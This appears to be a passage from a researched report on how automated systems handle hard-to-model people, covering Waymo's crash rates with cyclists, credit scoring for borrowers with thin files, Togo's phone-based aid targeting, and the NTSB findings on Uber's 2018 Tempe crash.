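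Nine crashes is a small number, but chance cannot plausibly explain the gap between nine and the expected 65. If the expected figure is right, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 74 to 94 per cent. The difference between cyclists and pedestrians, however, could easily be due to chance.

Rear-end collisions slightly lower Waymo's overall reduction, which makes the figure for cyclists look better by comparison. They make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, and a car can do little about a driver who runs into the back of it. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit about eight times for every time they hit someone else. Without rear-end crashes, Waymo's overall reduction would be 89 per cent, and cyclists would be doing about as well as everyone else instead of slightly better.

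The overall figure also depends very little on how cyclists fare. If Waymo had prevented no cyclist injury crashes, it would have had 238 injury crashes instead of 182, and could still have advertised a reduction of 77 per cent. The cyclist figure is available only because Waymo breaks down its results by type of crash.

### How good is the comparison?

Waymo's benchmark starts with police crash records and official estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where its taxis operate. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Two adjustments then raise or lower the human crash rate.

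The first adjustment allows for unreported crashes. Drivers often keep quiet to protect their insurance premiums, as IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out, while companies must report even minor collisions to the federal government. National research suggests that police never hear of 32 per cent of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the recorded number by 0.68. The conclusion doesn't depend on this adjustment. Without it, the expected number of cyclist injury crashes would be about 44 instead of 65, and the reduction would be 80 per cent instead of 86.

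The second adjustment is for location. Suppose human drivers have two crashes per million miles in a city's quiet districts and six in its busy ones, and do half their driving in each, so their average is four. If Waymo does 80 per cent of its driving in the busy districts, a fair benchmark is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2 crashes per million miles.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study, shows that location matters a great deal for cyclists. The researchers worked for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers. To account for unreported crashes, they read the companies' reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, rather than raising the human figure. Over 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68 per cent fewer of these crashes than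 human drivers and 81 per cent fewer that injured someone.

But they found no reduction for cyclists. Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, 1.19 times the human rate, with a confidence interval from 0.38 to 3.69. The result is compatible with anything from a 62 per cent reduction to more than three times the human rate.

Most of the disagreement comes from the human benchmark. Teoh and colleagues calculated that human drivers have 0.05 police-reported crashes with cyclists per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark works out at 0.24. Over 50 million miles, the lower rate would produce about 2.5 crashes and the higher one about 12, so a record of three crashes is slightly worse than the first but 75 per cent better than the second. Even without its adjustment for unreported crashes, Waymo's benchmark would be more than three times as high as Teoh and colleagues' figure, although it counts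 only crashes with injuries.

The most likely reason is that Teoh and colleagues used whole urban areas. Their San Francisco figures include Oakland and other surrounding places, whereas Waymo drove mainly in the city itself, where a driver probably meets more cyclists per mile. Waymo's benchmark is therefore a better match for the streets it drives on, and the company publishes the data so others can check it. Still, Waymo has an interest in the result, and an independent study of cyclists using all 271 million miles would be much more convincing than three crashes or the company's own calculation.

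Across all companies, and including cars with a human supervisor on board, the IIHS study also found five crashes with cyclists that were serious enough to report. The researchers judged that the automated car was, or might have been, the main contributor in three of the five, compared with 23 of the 159 crashes of all types. Five crashes are too few to establish a pattern, but they fit the view that cyclists remain unusually difficult for automated cars.

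Empty taxis also complicate the comparison. About half of driverless crashes involve a car with nobody in it, which makes the overall injury figures look better. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42 per cent of the apparent gap between driverless and human crashes in how often someone is hurt. Empty cars should affect the figures for cyclists much less, because an empty car can hurt a cyclist as badly as a full one.

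Both benchmarks include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so neither compares Waymo with good drivers. A study by the insurer Swiss Re, carried out with Waymo, used a tougher standard, drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and still found 90 per cent fewer injury claims against Waymo over 25 million miles. Professional drivers may be a harder test. Gothamist's *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* reports an analysis in which Waymo had more serious crashes per mile than New York's taxis and ride-hailing cars. Waymo had only tested in New York with a safety driver, so the analysis presumably compares its driving in other cities with professional driving in New York. Waymo's own benchmark for serious crashes is almost four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so a comparison across cities could mislead in either direction.

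### What made the difference?

Good sensors probably explain part of the result. Waymo's cars use cameras, radar and LiDAR to detect objects in every direction at once. A cycling advocate who took a ride recalled on Waymo's blog that the car's screen showed cyclists she couldn't see from the passenger seat. But in February 2024 a Waymo in San Francisco hit a cyclist who had been following a truck, which hid the cyclist until it was too late for the car to stop.

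Simulation helps when real examples are rare. *Beyond the bike lane* (Waymo, 2021) describes replaying real encounters with cyclists and altering them to create new ones, including a rider who covers 100 metres in two seconds. A company can produce millions of examples this way, but they will be less useful for behaviour its engineers didn't imagine.

When a driverless car can't predict what a cyclist will do, it can slow down and leave more room, an option that a speech recogniser lacks. This delays the passenger by a few seconds and makes an accurate prediction less important. Waymo says its cars give cyclists at least three feet when passing. Crash records cannot show how much of the improvement comes from predicting cyclists well and how much from driving cautiously around them, but caution can keep people reasonably safe even when they are hard to model.

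Waymo also has much stronger reasons to care about cyclists than a developer who simply minimises average error. Its parent company, Alphabet, can afford years of losses, but a single terrible crash can end a driverless-car programme. Teoh and colleagues note that one crash each was enough to shut down the programmes of Uber, whose test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and Cruise, whose car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023. By contrast, a speech recogniser's failure to understand a man with dysarthria rarely makes the news. Cyclist crashes make up only about 6 per cent of the injury crashes in Waymo's benchmark, but one of them could take up far more than 6 per cent of the company's attention.

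Legal responsibility is also clearer. When a human driver hits a cyclist, the driver is usually held responsible, not the car's maker, but Waymo is both driver and maker. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that police in California can now cite a company for its cars' traffic violations, though these rules came too late to explain a record that ends in June 2026.

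The choice of cities explains less of the crash record than it seems to. Vital City observes that driverless cars were developed mostly in places with wide streets, good weather and few pedestrians, with San Francisco the partial exception. But human drivers in those cities have the same advantages, and the benchmark accounts for them. The choice of cities matters more for whether the record will hold elsewhere. None of Waymo's five main areas has much snow, for example, and the London Cycling Campaign told road.cc that it was not yet clear whether the American results would carry over to London's congested streets.

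A good average for cyclists also doesn't guarantee a good result for every kind of cyclist. In *Driverless taxis in London must be bike safe*, Densham asks how the cars will respond to a rider who swerves round a pothole or a disabled person on a handcycle. If one in 1,000 cyclist injury crashes involved a handcycle, we would expect human drivers to have only 0.065 such crashes over Waymo's entire mileage. A record of zero handcycle crashes would therefore not prove that Waymo's cars are safe around handcycles, and engineers would have to test this directly.

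No available study separates these causes. Comparing companies with different sensors and budgets would help, but only Waymo publishes enough mileage to calculate a crash rate. The record therefore covers Waymo's cars rather than driverless cars in general.

### Harm that crash rates miss

Waymo's taxis sometimes stop in cycle lanes to pick up or drop off passengers. A cyclist then has to wait or move out into the traffic. If another car hits a cyclist who moves out, the crash doesn't count in Waymo's comparison, which includes only crashes in which something touched the Waymo. The human benchmark leaves out such crashes too, so the comparison is fair, but it doesn't measure the danger to cyclists from blocked lanes.

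Passengers can also hurt cyclists by opening a door. In June 2025 Jenifer Hanki, a 26-year-old cyclist, sued Waymo and Alphabet over a crash in San Francisco. Her lawsuit says a Waymo taxi stopped in a cycle lane and a passenger opened the back door into her, throwing her against a second Waymo that was also blocking the lane. She suffered brain and spine injuries. Waymo's cars have a system that warns passengers of approaching cyclists, and the lawsuit alleges it failed. Even a perfect prediction of her path would not have prevented this crash unless the car had also stopped in a sensible place and got its passenger to wait.

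In spring 2026, road.cc reported an allegation that Waymo had told cycling campaigners that keeping its cars out of cycle lanes was "too high a bar", because customers wanted to get out there. The story appeared as Waymo was starting tests in London, but the allegation came from Christopher White, who runs San Francisco's bicycle coalition. He said that companies had described stopping in cycle lanes as normal practice and as what customers expect. Waymo denied making the claim and said that its cars take the safest action available and often drive down the street or round the block to find a suitable place to stop.

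White's direct quotations in the article do not include the words "too high a bar", and no recording or document shows who said what. In November, the headline of road.cc's *New patent enables driverless taxis to brake or swerve* (2026) nevertheless attributed the remark to Waymo.

San Francisco gave Waymo 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, according to *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026). The tickets were for illegal parking in general, not only in cycle lanes. The fines came to $957,008, or about $115 a ticket and $12,000 a week, which is a small expense for a company of this size. The city's transport agency tells ride-hailing cars to use loading zones instead of cycle lanes (Hoodline, 2026), but a legal space may be some way from where the passenger wants to go.

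Cycle lanes are easy to model because they stay in the same place and a company can put them on its maps. Stopping in them is a decision about whose convenience matters more. A Waymo policy manager who cycles herself more or less acknowledged this in Streetsblog USA (2026), saying that cycle lanes and kerb space involve trade-offs that rarely have a perfect solution. A company can therefore work hard to avoid hitting cyclists and still leave its cars in their way. Since difficulty of prediction does not explain why the cars stop there, the reason may be the wishes of paying customers.

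Crash rates also leave out near misses. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a CNN investigation collected hundreds of complaints and other records about Waymo's cars, including close calls with cyclists and wheelchair users. Waymo replied that such incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides, which may also be true. Nobody collects comparable complaints about human drivers, so the investigation shows what kinds of trouble occur but not whether they are more common than with human drivers. An Arizona bill requiring companies to report near misses would have helped, but it failed.

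More driverless taxis could also mean more traffic. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar*, cites a report that Waymos spend nearly 15 per cent more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars. Although this is a good reason to worry about congestion, it is weak evidence that more cyclists will be injured. If Waymo's estimate of an 86 per cent reduction is right, driverless cars would have to drive about seven miles for every human-driven mile they replaced to cancel out the benefit.

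### Cheaper systems

Most cyclists will encounter cars with automatic emergency braking long before they regularly encounter a Waymo. These systems monitor the road ahead, usually with a camera, radar or both, and brake if the driver is about to hit something. In 2013, Volvo sold the first one that could respond to cyclists.

The record of automatic braking looks much more like the pattern that cyclists feared. Waymo says on its safety page that the technology reduces rear-end crashes by about 50 per cent. Since these are about a quarter of all crashes, it would prevent roughly one crash in eight. Waymo also says that current safety systems are not yet significantly reducing crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The company is not a neutral judge of a rival technology, but the difference makes sense because the back of a car is large, has a familiar shape and usually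 stays in its lane.

Olaf Op den Camp, who led the design of Europe's braking test for cyclists, expected from the start that cyclists would be harder to protect because their movements are so difficult to predict. An emergency braking system leaves ordinary driving to a human and steps in only at the last moment, when braking for a cyclist who was never in danger could cause a rear-end crash. A driverless taxi can slow down several seconds earlier at little risk.

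The contrast suggests that machines can protect cyclists, but that doing it well may take more equipment and more control over the car than the systems sold to ordinary buyers have. It doesn't show how much of the difference comes from expensive sensors, which could be measured by fitting both kinds of system with the same sensors and running them through the same encounters.

### Trouble on the freeway

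Waymo began offering driverless freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025, and twice had to withdraw from freeways in 2026. Freeways look easier to drive on than other roads because they have no cyclists, pedestrians or traffic lights, and everyone on each side goes the same way.

In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into construction zones. Seven more entered closed sections in San Francisco in May, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Waymo suspended freeway trips that month and in June recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles to correct the software. According to the recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, some cars failed to recognise the construction zone and some gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

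Waymo gradually resumed freeway trips from late July. On 5 November, three Waymos entered a closed section of Highway 101 south of San Francisco. A few days later, another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*). On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips everywhere, though it continued testing with specialists behind the wheel.

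Roadworks are hard to model for much the same reasons as cyclists. They are uncommon on any given mile and differ from one another. They also change overnight, so yesterday's map can be wrong. Waymo's corrections between May and July evidently did not cover enough of the variations. Predictable traffic had made the road look easy, but on a few unusual stretches, cars travelling at speed put workers at risk.

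Nobody was hurt in the November incidents and no car hit anything, so they would not have worsened Waymo's crash rate. The company's published comparison covers only ordinary streets anyway. The regulator acted on what the cars did instead of waiting for an injury, which is sensible when one mistake could kill several people.

Waymo first narrowed its operating limits by choice, and in November California required it to. This makes road workers clearly safer, and passengers lose only the faster route. It would be worse for a company to avoid streets because many people cycle there, since residents would lose the service and engineers would lose the chance to learn from those cyclists. Waymo has instead kept driving in San Francisco, the most useful place to test its claim to be safe around cyclists. By June its taxis had covered 82 million miles in the wider Bay Area.

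## Credit and aid records: workers with informal or irregular income

A lender who cannot tell whether a casual worker will repay has two main options, which are to charge more or refuse the loan. Both are cruder than what a driverless taxi can do when it cannot predict a cyclist, which is slow down. Whether the worker gets a loan, and at what price, therefore depends heavily on which records exist.

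### How past borrowing becomes a score

An American credit score estimates how likely someone is to fall about 90 days behind on a debt within two years. Lenders report their customers' accounts to credit bureaus. A scoring company compares old files with what the borrowers later repaid, and applies the resulting formula to each new file. The main ingredients, according to Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, are the number of accounts, the length of the history, past defaults, how much of the available credit the person uses, and the mix of loan types. The usual scale is

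*score = a + b × ln(probability of repaying ÷ probability of defaulting)*

where *a* and *b* are constants. If odds of 20 to 1 gave a score of 680 and each doubling of the odds added 40 points, someone with odds of 40 to 1 would score 720.

All five ingredients come from borrowing. Income is not among them, partly because of regulation, and lenders check it separately. Mortgage payments usually count but rent does not, and many payday loans also go unreported, as Tucker points out. A worker who has paid rent on time for ten years, takes wages in cash and borrows from a cousin in bad months can have an empty credit file. They may also fail the income check because they have no payslips.

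Leaving rent out of credit files affects some groups more than others. According to Tucker, Black Americans occupy 8 per cent of owner-occupied homes but 19 per cent of rented ones. Thin files also tend to stay thin, because people who have them get fewer loans with which to build a credit history.

### How many adults have no score?

An estimated 13.5 million adults in the United States had no credit record in December 2010, according to *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara and Luce, 2025). This corrects the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's widely cited 2015 estimate of 25.9 million.

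The regulator had subtracted the number of credit records from the number of adults in the census, so each record missing from its data wrongly added one person to the count of adults without a record. The data lacked files containing only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts. David Silberman, a former official of the regulator, agreed that the omission "certainly was material", according to American Banker's *Credit invisibility is half the problem we thought it was*.

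The correction had a much smaller effect on the number of people without a score, because most of the missing files were too old or too thin to score. The table shows shares of American adults.

| | No record | Record but no score | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, original estimate | 11.0% | 8.3% | 80.7% |
| 2010, corrected | 5.8% | 12.7% | 81.6% |
| 2020 | 2.7% | 9.8% | 87.5% |

By 2020 only 7 million adults had no credit record, but about 32 million had no credit score. Most of the 32 million had a file, but it was out of date or held too little payment history. Another company's formula might score some of them, since each company sets its own minimum requirements for a file.

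The subtraction can also undercount people without files, because someone with two unlinked files counts as two people. Kambara and Luce tried to prevent this by discarding files that disappeared within four years, on the assumption that they were fragments of other files. They did not break down the corrected figures by income or occupation, so the number of informal workers among the 32 million is unknown. But the fall since 2010 suggests that much credit invisibility can be fixed.

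### Scores that say less about some borrowers

A person's credit score may not be very accurate. Blattner and Nelson examined the credit files of 50 million anonymous Americans from 2009 to 2017, linked to property records and marketing data. They inferred ethnicity from names and addresses, and classed mortgage applicants as low-income if their estimated incomes were in the bottom quarter.

To estimate whether rejected applicants would have repaid a mortgage, they checked whether those applicants fell 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans, in the two years after applying. This is a reasonable substitute because, among people who did get a mortgage, falling behind on other debts was closely correlated with falling behind on the mortgage.

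The main measure of accuracy was the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen person who kept up with payments above a randomly chosen person who defaulted. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect score 1. The measure was 7 per cent lower for ethnic minority applicants than for others, and 9 per cent lower for low-income applicants than for better-off ones.

The scoring formula or the files themselves could cause such a gap. To test the formula, Blattner and Nelson built their own models from 364,979 applicants' files, using up to 219 facts about each person. They trained a separate model for each group, in case the same facts meant different things for different groups. They also gave the smaller groups more weight, in case the larger ones had dominated the training. Neither change made much difference. When they cut the non-minority sample to the size of the minority one, accuracy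 for non-minority applicants did not fall much, so a shortage of minority examples was not the problem.

Differences like these in people's credit files explained much more of the gap in accuracy, about half of it. The accuracy measure was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts, compared with 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. They were also about twice as likely to have a serious default on file, and scores were less accurate for people with such a default (0.72) than for people without one (0.82).

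The other half was concentrated among people who had never defaulted. Their first default was harder to predict if they belonged to a disadvantaged group. Blattner and Nelson added payday loan records to their models, but the gap did not shrink. They suggest that disadvantaged groups' incomes may be more exposed to sudden shocks, which would make a first default hard to predict from past borrowing. This explanation would fit casual workers well, although the study did not look at irregular pay directly.

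In these results, most of the problem comes from noisy data rather than a shortage of examples, so a person with a thin credit file would benefit more from a fuller record than from a better scoring model.

### Are these borrowers simply riskier?

Minority and low-income applicants had a higher average risk of default, so a lender could reply that it turns them down for that reason and that a more accurate score would only confirm it. To separate risk from noise, Blattner and Nelson modeled a lender who combines a credit score with other information and gives less weight to noisier signals, much as Aigner and Cain's formula does.

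The model required an estimate of how risky borrowers were at the very edge of approval. American regulators regularly examine whether banks lend enough in poorer areas, and banks tend to lend more there shortly before an examination. Dividing the extra defaults by the extra loans gives the default rate at the edge, which was 6.9 per cent for minority borrowers and 6.3 per cent for others. The minority borrowers who barely qualified were therefore no safer than the others, whereas they should have been noticeably safer if prejudiced lenders had been holding minority applicants to a higher standard.

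Using the model, Blattner and Nelson estimated that random error in minority applicants' scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large as in other applicants' scores. About 35 per cent of minority applicants got a mortgage, compared with more than 50 per cent of others. The researchers then calculated that making minority applicants' scores as precise as everyone else's would raise their approval rate by 8 percentage points, closing about half the gap. Nearly half of the increase would come from approving people whom lenders had wrongly rejected.

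For low-income applicants, the same improvement would raise the approval rate by only 0.8 points. With better scores, lenders would approve some safe borrowers they now reject, but they would also reject some risky ones they now approve by mistake. Noise therefore explains about half of the approval gap for minority applicants and very little of it for low-income ones. The low-income estimate is less certain, because examinations had a weaker effect on lending to that group.

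The lender's reply is therefore partly right, particularly about poor applicants. Small loans to poor applicants can also be unprofitable even when they aren't risky. If checking an application costs a lender $100, that is 10 per cent of a $1,000 loan but 0.5 per cent of a $20,000 one. A more accurate score would not remove this cost, although automation may reduce it.

The study covers people who applied for mortgages, more than 90 per cent of whom already had a loan on file. Noise could matter more for people with almost no credit record, who seldom apply. The calculation also assumes perfect competition between lenders and holds everything except the scores constant. On the other hand, lenders already compensate for some of the noise. When Blattner and Nelson removed all information except the credit score from their model, wrongful rejections rose most among the disadvantaged groups.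 A company that replaces a loan officer's file with a score alone could therefore wrongly reject more people from these groups.

### What data brokers know about poorer people

Commercial profiles have gaps similar to those in credit files, which limits their use in filling them. *Data Deserts and Black Boxes* (Neumann, Tucker and colleagues, 2024) reports five field tests of 15 data brokers. People with higher incomes or in affluent areas were more likely to have a profile, and their profiles were more likely to be accurate. The researchers link this to how long people spend online and how many devices they own.

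The accuracy of the brokers' profiles depended mainly on who was being profiled. Differences between their methods explained almost none of the variation in accuracy, though they helped explain who had a profile at all. As with credit scores, fuller records seem likely to help more than a better formula.

Even when a person has a profile, it can be inaccurate. According to slides by Neumann and Tucker, only three of the fourteen brokers in the test Tucker described identified people's gender correctly more than half the time, so the rest did no better than a coin toss. Richer people, better-educated people and homeowners were more likely to have accurate profiles.

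In *Measuring Biases in a Data Broker's Coverage*, Kaplan, Mislove and Sapieżyński (2022) measured both kinds of failure at Experian, a large broker. They took the names and addresses of 35,720 registered voters in North Carolina, with equal numbers of white, Black, Asian and Hispanic people, and paid Experian about 1.5 cents per person for their ages. They used the ages in the voter records as the correct answers.

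| | Correct age | Wrong age | No match |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 64% | 17% | 18% |
| Black | 59% | 20% | 21% |
| Asian | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Hispanic | 51% | 23% | 27% |

Within every ethnic group, people in poorer areas were less likely to have a match. Experian had the correct age for 67 per cent of white voters in the least poor areas and 45 per cent of Hispanic voters in the poorest. The ethnic differences remained after Kaplan and colleagues allowed for age, gender and local poverty.

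The service was for marketing, and Experian's credit files may be better. But brokers also sell identity checks, and Kaplan and colleagues cite reports that some people could not get a COVID-19 vaccine because such a check failed. Everyone in the sample was on the electoral roll, so the results may overstate how well the service works for people who appear on no official list.

### Novissi: paying informal workers in Togo

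In Togo, a West African country of about eight million people, the government has no income records for most of the population. When it imposed a lockdown in April 2020, it needed to pay people who could no longer work, but it had no register of poor households and no time to build one.

The government instead used its voter register, updated in late 2019, which listed people's occupations. Informal workers around the capital, Lomé, could use a basic mobile phone to dial in, enter their voter number and receive money. The programme, called Novissi, paid women about $22.50 a month and men about $20, for three months. This first phase reached about 510,000 people.

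In this case, the automated system reached informal workers without predicting anything. The voter register already recorded that they worked informally, so a simple rule could find them. The system reached them faster than a conventional one could have, because its designers used a record that informal workers had.

A later phase, run with the charity GiveDirectly, used machine learning to find the poorest people in rural areas (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022, *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*). Wealth estimates from satellite images first identified the 100 poorest cantons, Togo's smallest districts. The researchers then surveyed 8,915 phone users in these cantons by telephone and trained a model to predict their poverty from records of their phone use. The government paid the phone users the model ranked as poorest.

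There was enough money for 29 per cent of people in the area. The table shows the exclusion error, meaning the share of the poorest 29 per cent that each method would miss. The second column comes from a simulation of a nationwide programme.

| Method | Rural programme | National simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest prefectures (large districts) | 61% | 55% |
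| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Informal occupation (original rule) | 78% | 76% |
| Poorest type of occupation | 59% | 48% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Index of household possessions | 70% | 46% |
| Ten-question poverty score | not available | 40% |
| Proxy means test | not available | 37% |

The last three methods would have required a national register of households, which Togo lacked. A proxy means test estimates a household's consumption from facts that are easier to check, such as its possessions.

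Phone records did better than every other method available for the rural programme, but only slightly better than a good simple rule. With 60,000 payments, the phone model would reach about 28,200 of the poorest people, and a rule based on the poorest type of occupation would reach about 24,600. In the national simulation, paying only farm workers did slightly better than the phone model. The original rule did worse than choosing at random, because informal workers are often not the poorest people in Togo. The first phase aimed to help people who had lost work, so this was not a failure on its own terms, but it does show that people who are hard to record are not necessarily poor.

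All the error estimates for the rural programme are uncertain. The telephone survey could not measure consumption, so the researchers compared each method with a proxy means test, which captured only about 48 per cent of the variation in consumption.

The model's mistakes were also only one reason why people got nothing. About 40 per cent of eligible people tried to register, and 72 per cent of those succeeded. Some 27 per cent of registrations did not match any usable phone records, and the model identified 47 per cent of the poorest. If these steps were independent, the share of the poorest who got through would be

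*0.40 × 0.72 × 0.73 × 0.47 = 10%*

The steps overlap, so the true share may be quite different. But even a perfect model would raise it only to 21 per cent. Advertising the programme better and simplifying registration, which took four attempts on average, could have helped as much as a better algorithm.

Phone ownership affects who can benefit. In rural areas, 33 per cent of women owned a phone, compared with 71 per cent of men. J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data* notes that letting people register a SIM card on a shared phone reduced the problem, but that about 15 per cent of households had no phone. Aiken and colleagues found that the model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men. But they checked only households with phone records, so they could not detect the exclusion of women who had no phone.

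The model and its phone data also need frequent updating. When either was about 18 months old, the share of payments that would go to the poorest fell by 10 to 14 per cent, almost cancelling the method's advantage over choosing recipients by district. A government that wants to keep using phone records must therefore keep paying for surveys. Aiken and colleagues recommend the method as a supplement for emergencies, not a replacement for a good register.

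### Lending on bank-account records

Cash-flow lending takes roughly the same approach to credit that Novissi took to aid, using a record the person already has. With the applicant's permission, the lender reads several months of bank transactions, which can show deposits, rent, bills and overdrafts even if the applicant has never had a loan.

Suppose a casual worker earns $4,000 in March and nothing in April, and wants a loan with payments of $200 a month. A lender that looks only at April will see no income. One that averages the two months will see $2,000 a month, but won't know whether the worker still has any of the money in April. The worker's bank balance would show that. If the worker spends $1,700 a month on everything else, $2,100 remains after the March loan payment, which is enough for April's spending and loan payment of $1,900. A worker with the same earnings who spends everything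 in March will miss the April payment. Income averaging was also central to Robodebt, an Australian benefits scandal.

Bank account records can show income shocks and the savings available to absorb them, information that credit files lack. Blattner and Nelson found first defaults especially hard to predict, possibly because of such shocks. They did not test bank records, however, and adding payday-loan data did not narrow the gap, so additional records do not always help. Trial loans to applicants whom the usual score rejects would show whether account data do.

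Better information also might not lead to many more loans. In Blattner and Nelson's calculation, more precise scores barely raised approvals for low-income applicants. Bank records could have a similar effect, because careful savers would gain and people who are often overdrawn would lose. They also miss cash wages that are never deposited, so the account of a worker paid this way looks much like that of someone without a job.

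### The price of being recorded

Reporting rent is the most obvious way to add to a tenant's credit file, but Tucker cites a fee of $5 a month. A tenant with $3,000 of debt would need an interest rate two percentage points lower to recover that $60 a year. The tenant may get nothing for the money, because credit bureaus need not include rent and lenders need not consider it. Small landlords may also find reporting too much trouble. Tucker warns that compulsory reporting could raise rents, and that nobody knows how much it would improve the accuracy of credit scores.

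Reporting rent to credit bureaus carries an additional risk for people with irregular pay. A tenant who pays late in months with little or no income but always catches up might have a good private arrangement with the landlord. Once a bureau records the late payments, every lender can see them. Reporting only on-time payments would avoid this, but lenders would learn less from the record and might reasonably trust it less.

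Records can also help companies exploit people. In 2013 a US Senate committee found brokers selling lists of financially vulnerable consumers under names such as "Rural and Barely Making It" and "Credit Crunched: City Families", according to Duke University (2023). These lists are evidence against the idea that companies ignore poor people because they can't make money from them. A broker can profit from identifying a poor neighbourhood for advertisers without knowing enough about any one resident to help that person get a loan.

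Neumann and Tucker suggest that inaccurate data may be a bigger concern than privacy for people on low incomes. The American law article *Privacy, Poverty, and Big Data* gives reason to doubt this, arguing that low-income people are especially exposed to "networked privacy" harms, in which they are judged on the behaviour of people they know as well as their own. A score based on phone calls could easily do this if it rated people as worse risks for calling others who are in debt.

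Governments can also use records against the people in them. Tucker cites efforts to use American housing data to find citizens in public housing who live with undocumented relatives, in order to remove the whole household. A family in that position has good reason to avoid any new database, even one meant to make loans cheaper.

Tucker's proposals on missing data would exempt people who deliberately leave no records, such as those who avoid credit cards and smartphones. Protecting them from the effects of other people's choices is harder. Suppose half of the applicants without a credit score have a 5 per cent risk of default and half have a 15 per cent risk. If nobody shares bank records, a lender will treat them all as a 10 per cent risk. If nearly all the safer applicants start sharing theirs, the lender will treat those who refuse as a risk of almost 15 per cent. Anyone who uses their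 legal right to refuse will then pay more for credit, including the few safe applicants who simply value their privacy.

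## Official inquiries and interviews with the people affected

Crash records and credit files can show how well a system works, but rarely why its designers built it as they did. Official inquiries can often uncover those reasons, and interviews show how people cope when a system fails them.

### A woman with a bicycle in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a dry, lit road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no marked crossing. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

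Uber's system classed each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its previous positions and from a typical goal for its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was usually to drive along that lane. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, and the system assumed they would stay where they were. Whenever an object's class changed, the system ignored its earlier positions.

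| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
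| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the woman early enough, when she was about 350 feet away, but the system failed to predict where she would go. It needed at least two positions to work out which way she was moving, and each time it reclassified her, it was left with only one. Until the last moments, it predicted that she would stand still or travel along the next lane, when she was walking across that lane towards the car.

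Classifying her correctly might not have been enough. The system assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only if they were near a marked crossing. Anywhere else, it could predict a crossing only from their movement, and only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

Uber's staff knew that people cross outside crosswalks. The company trained the operators behind the wheel to watch for jaywalkers, and used motorised dummies to simulate pedestrians. Operators told investigators that they encountered jaywalkers routinely, according to one passage of the report, or occasionally, according to another. By then Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Mid-block crossings are not rare in street data, even if people walking bicycles may be.

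The remedy seems to have been fairly simple. Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. When the company simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the system recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This suggests that her path was hard to predict mainly because of choices Uber had made, though a company's simulation of a crash it has already studied is weak evidence that its new software is good in general.

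Uber's car held its speed at about 44 mph, although the object's changing classification was a good reason to slow down. When the system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second, while the car travelled about 19 metres. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. The system also would not brake hard if that would only make an unavoidable crash less severe.

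Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. The car's emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

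Uber relied on the operator to intervene, but her phone was streaming a television show, and she spent about a third of the drive looking down. The NTSB concluded that her inattention was the probable cause of the crash, since an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. It also blamed Uber's poor safety procedures, Arizona's weak oversight, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there, which methamphetamine may have affected. The wrong assumption about pedestrians was one of several failures, and better supervision could have prevented the death without any improvement in prediction.

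### Robodebt and the average fortnight

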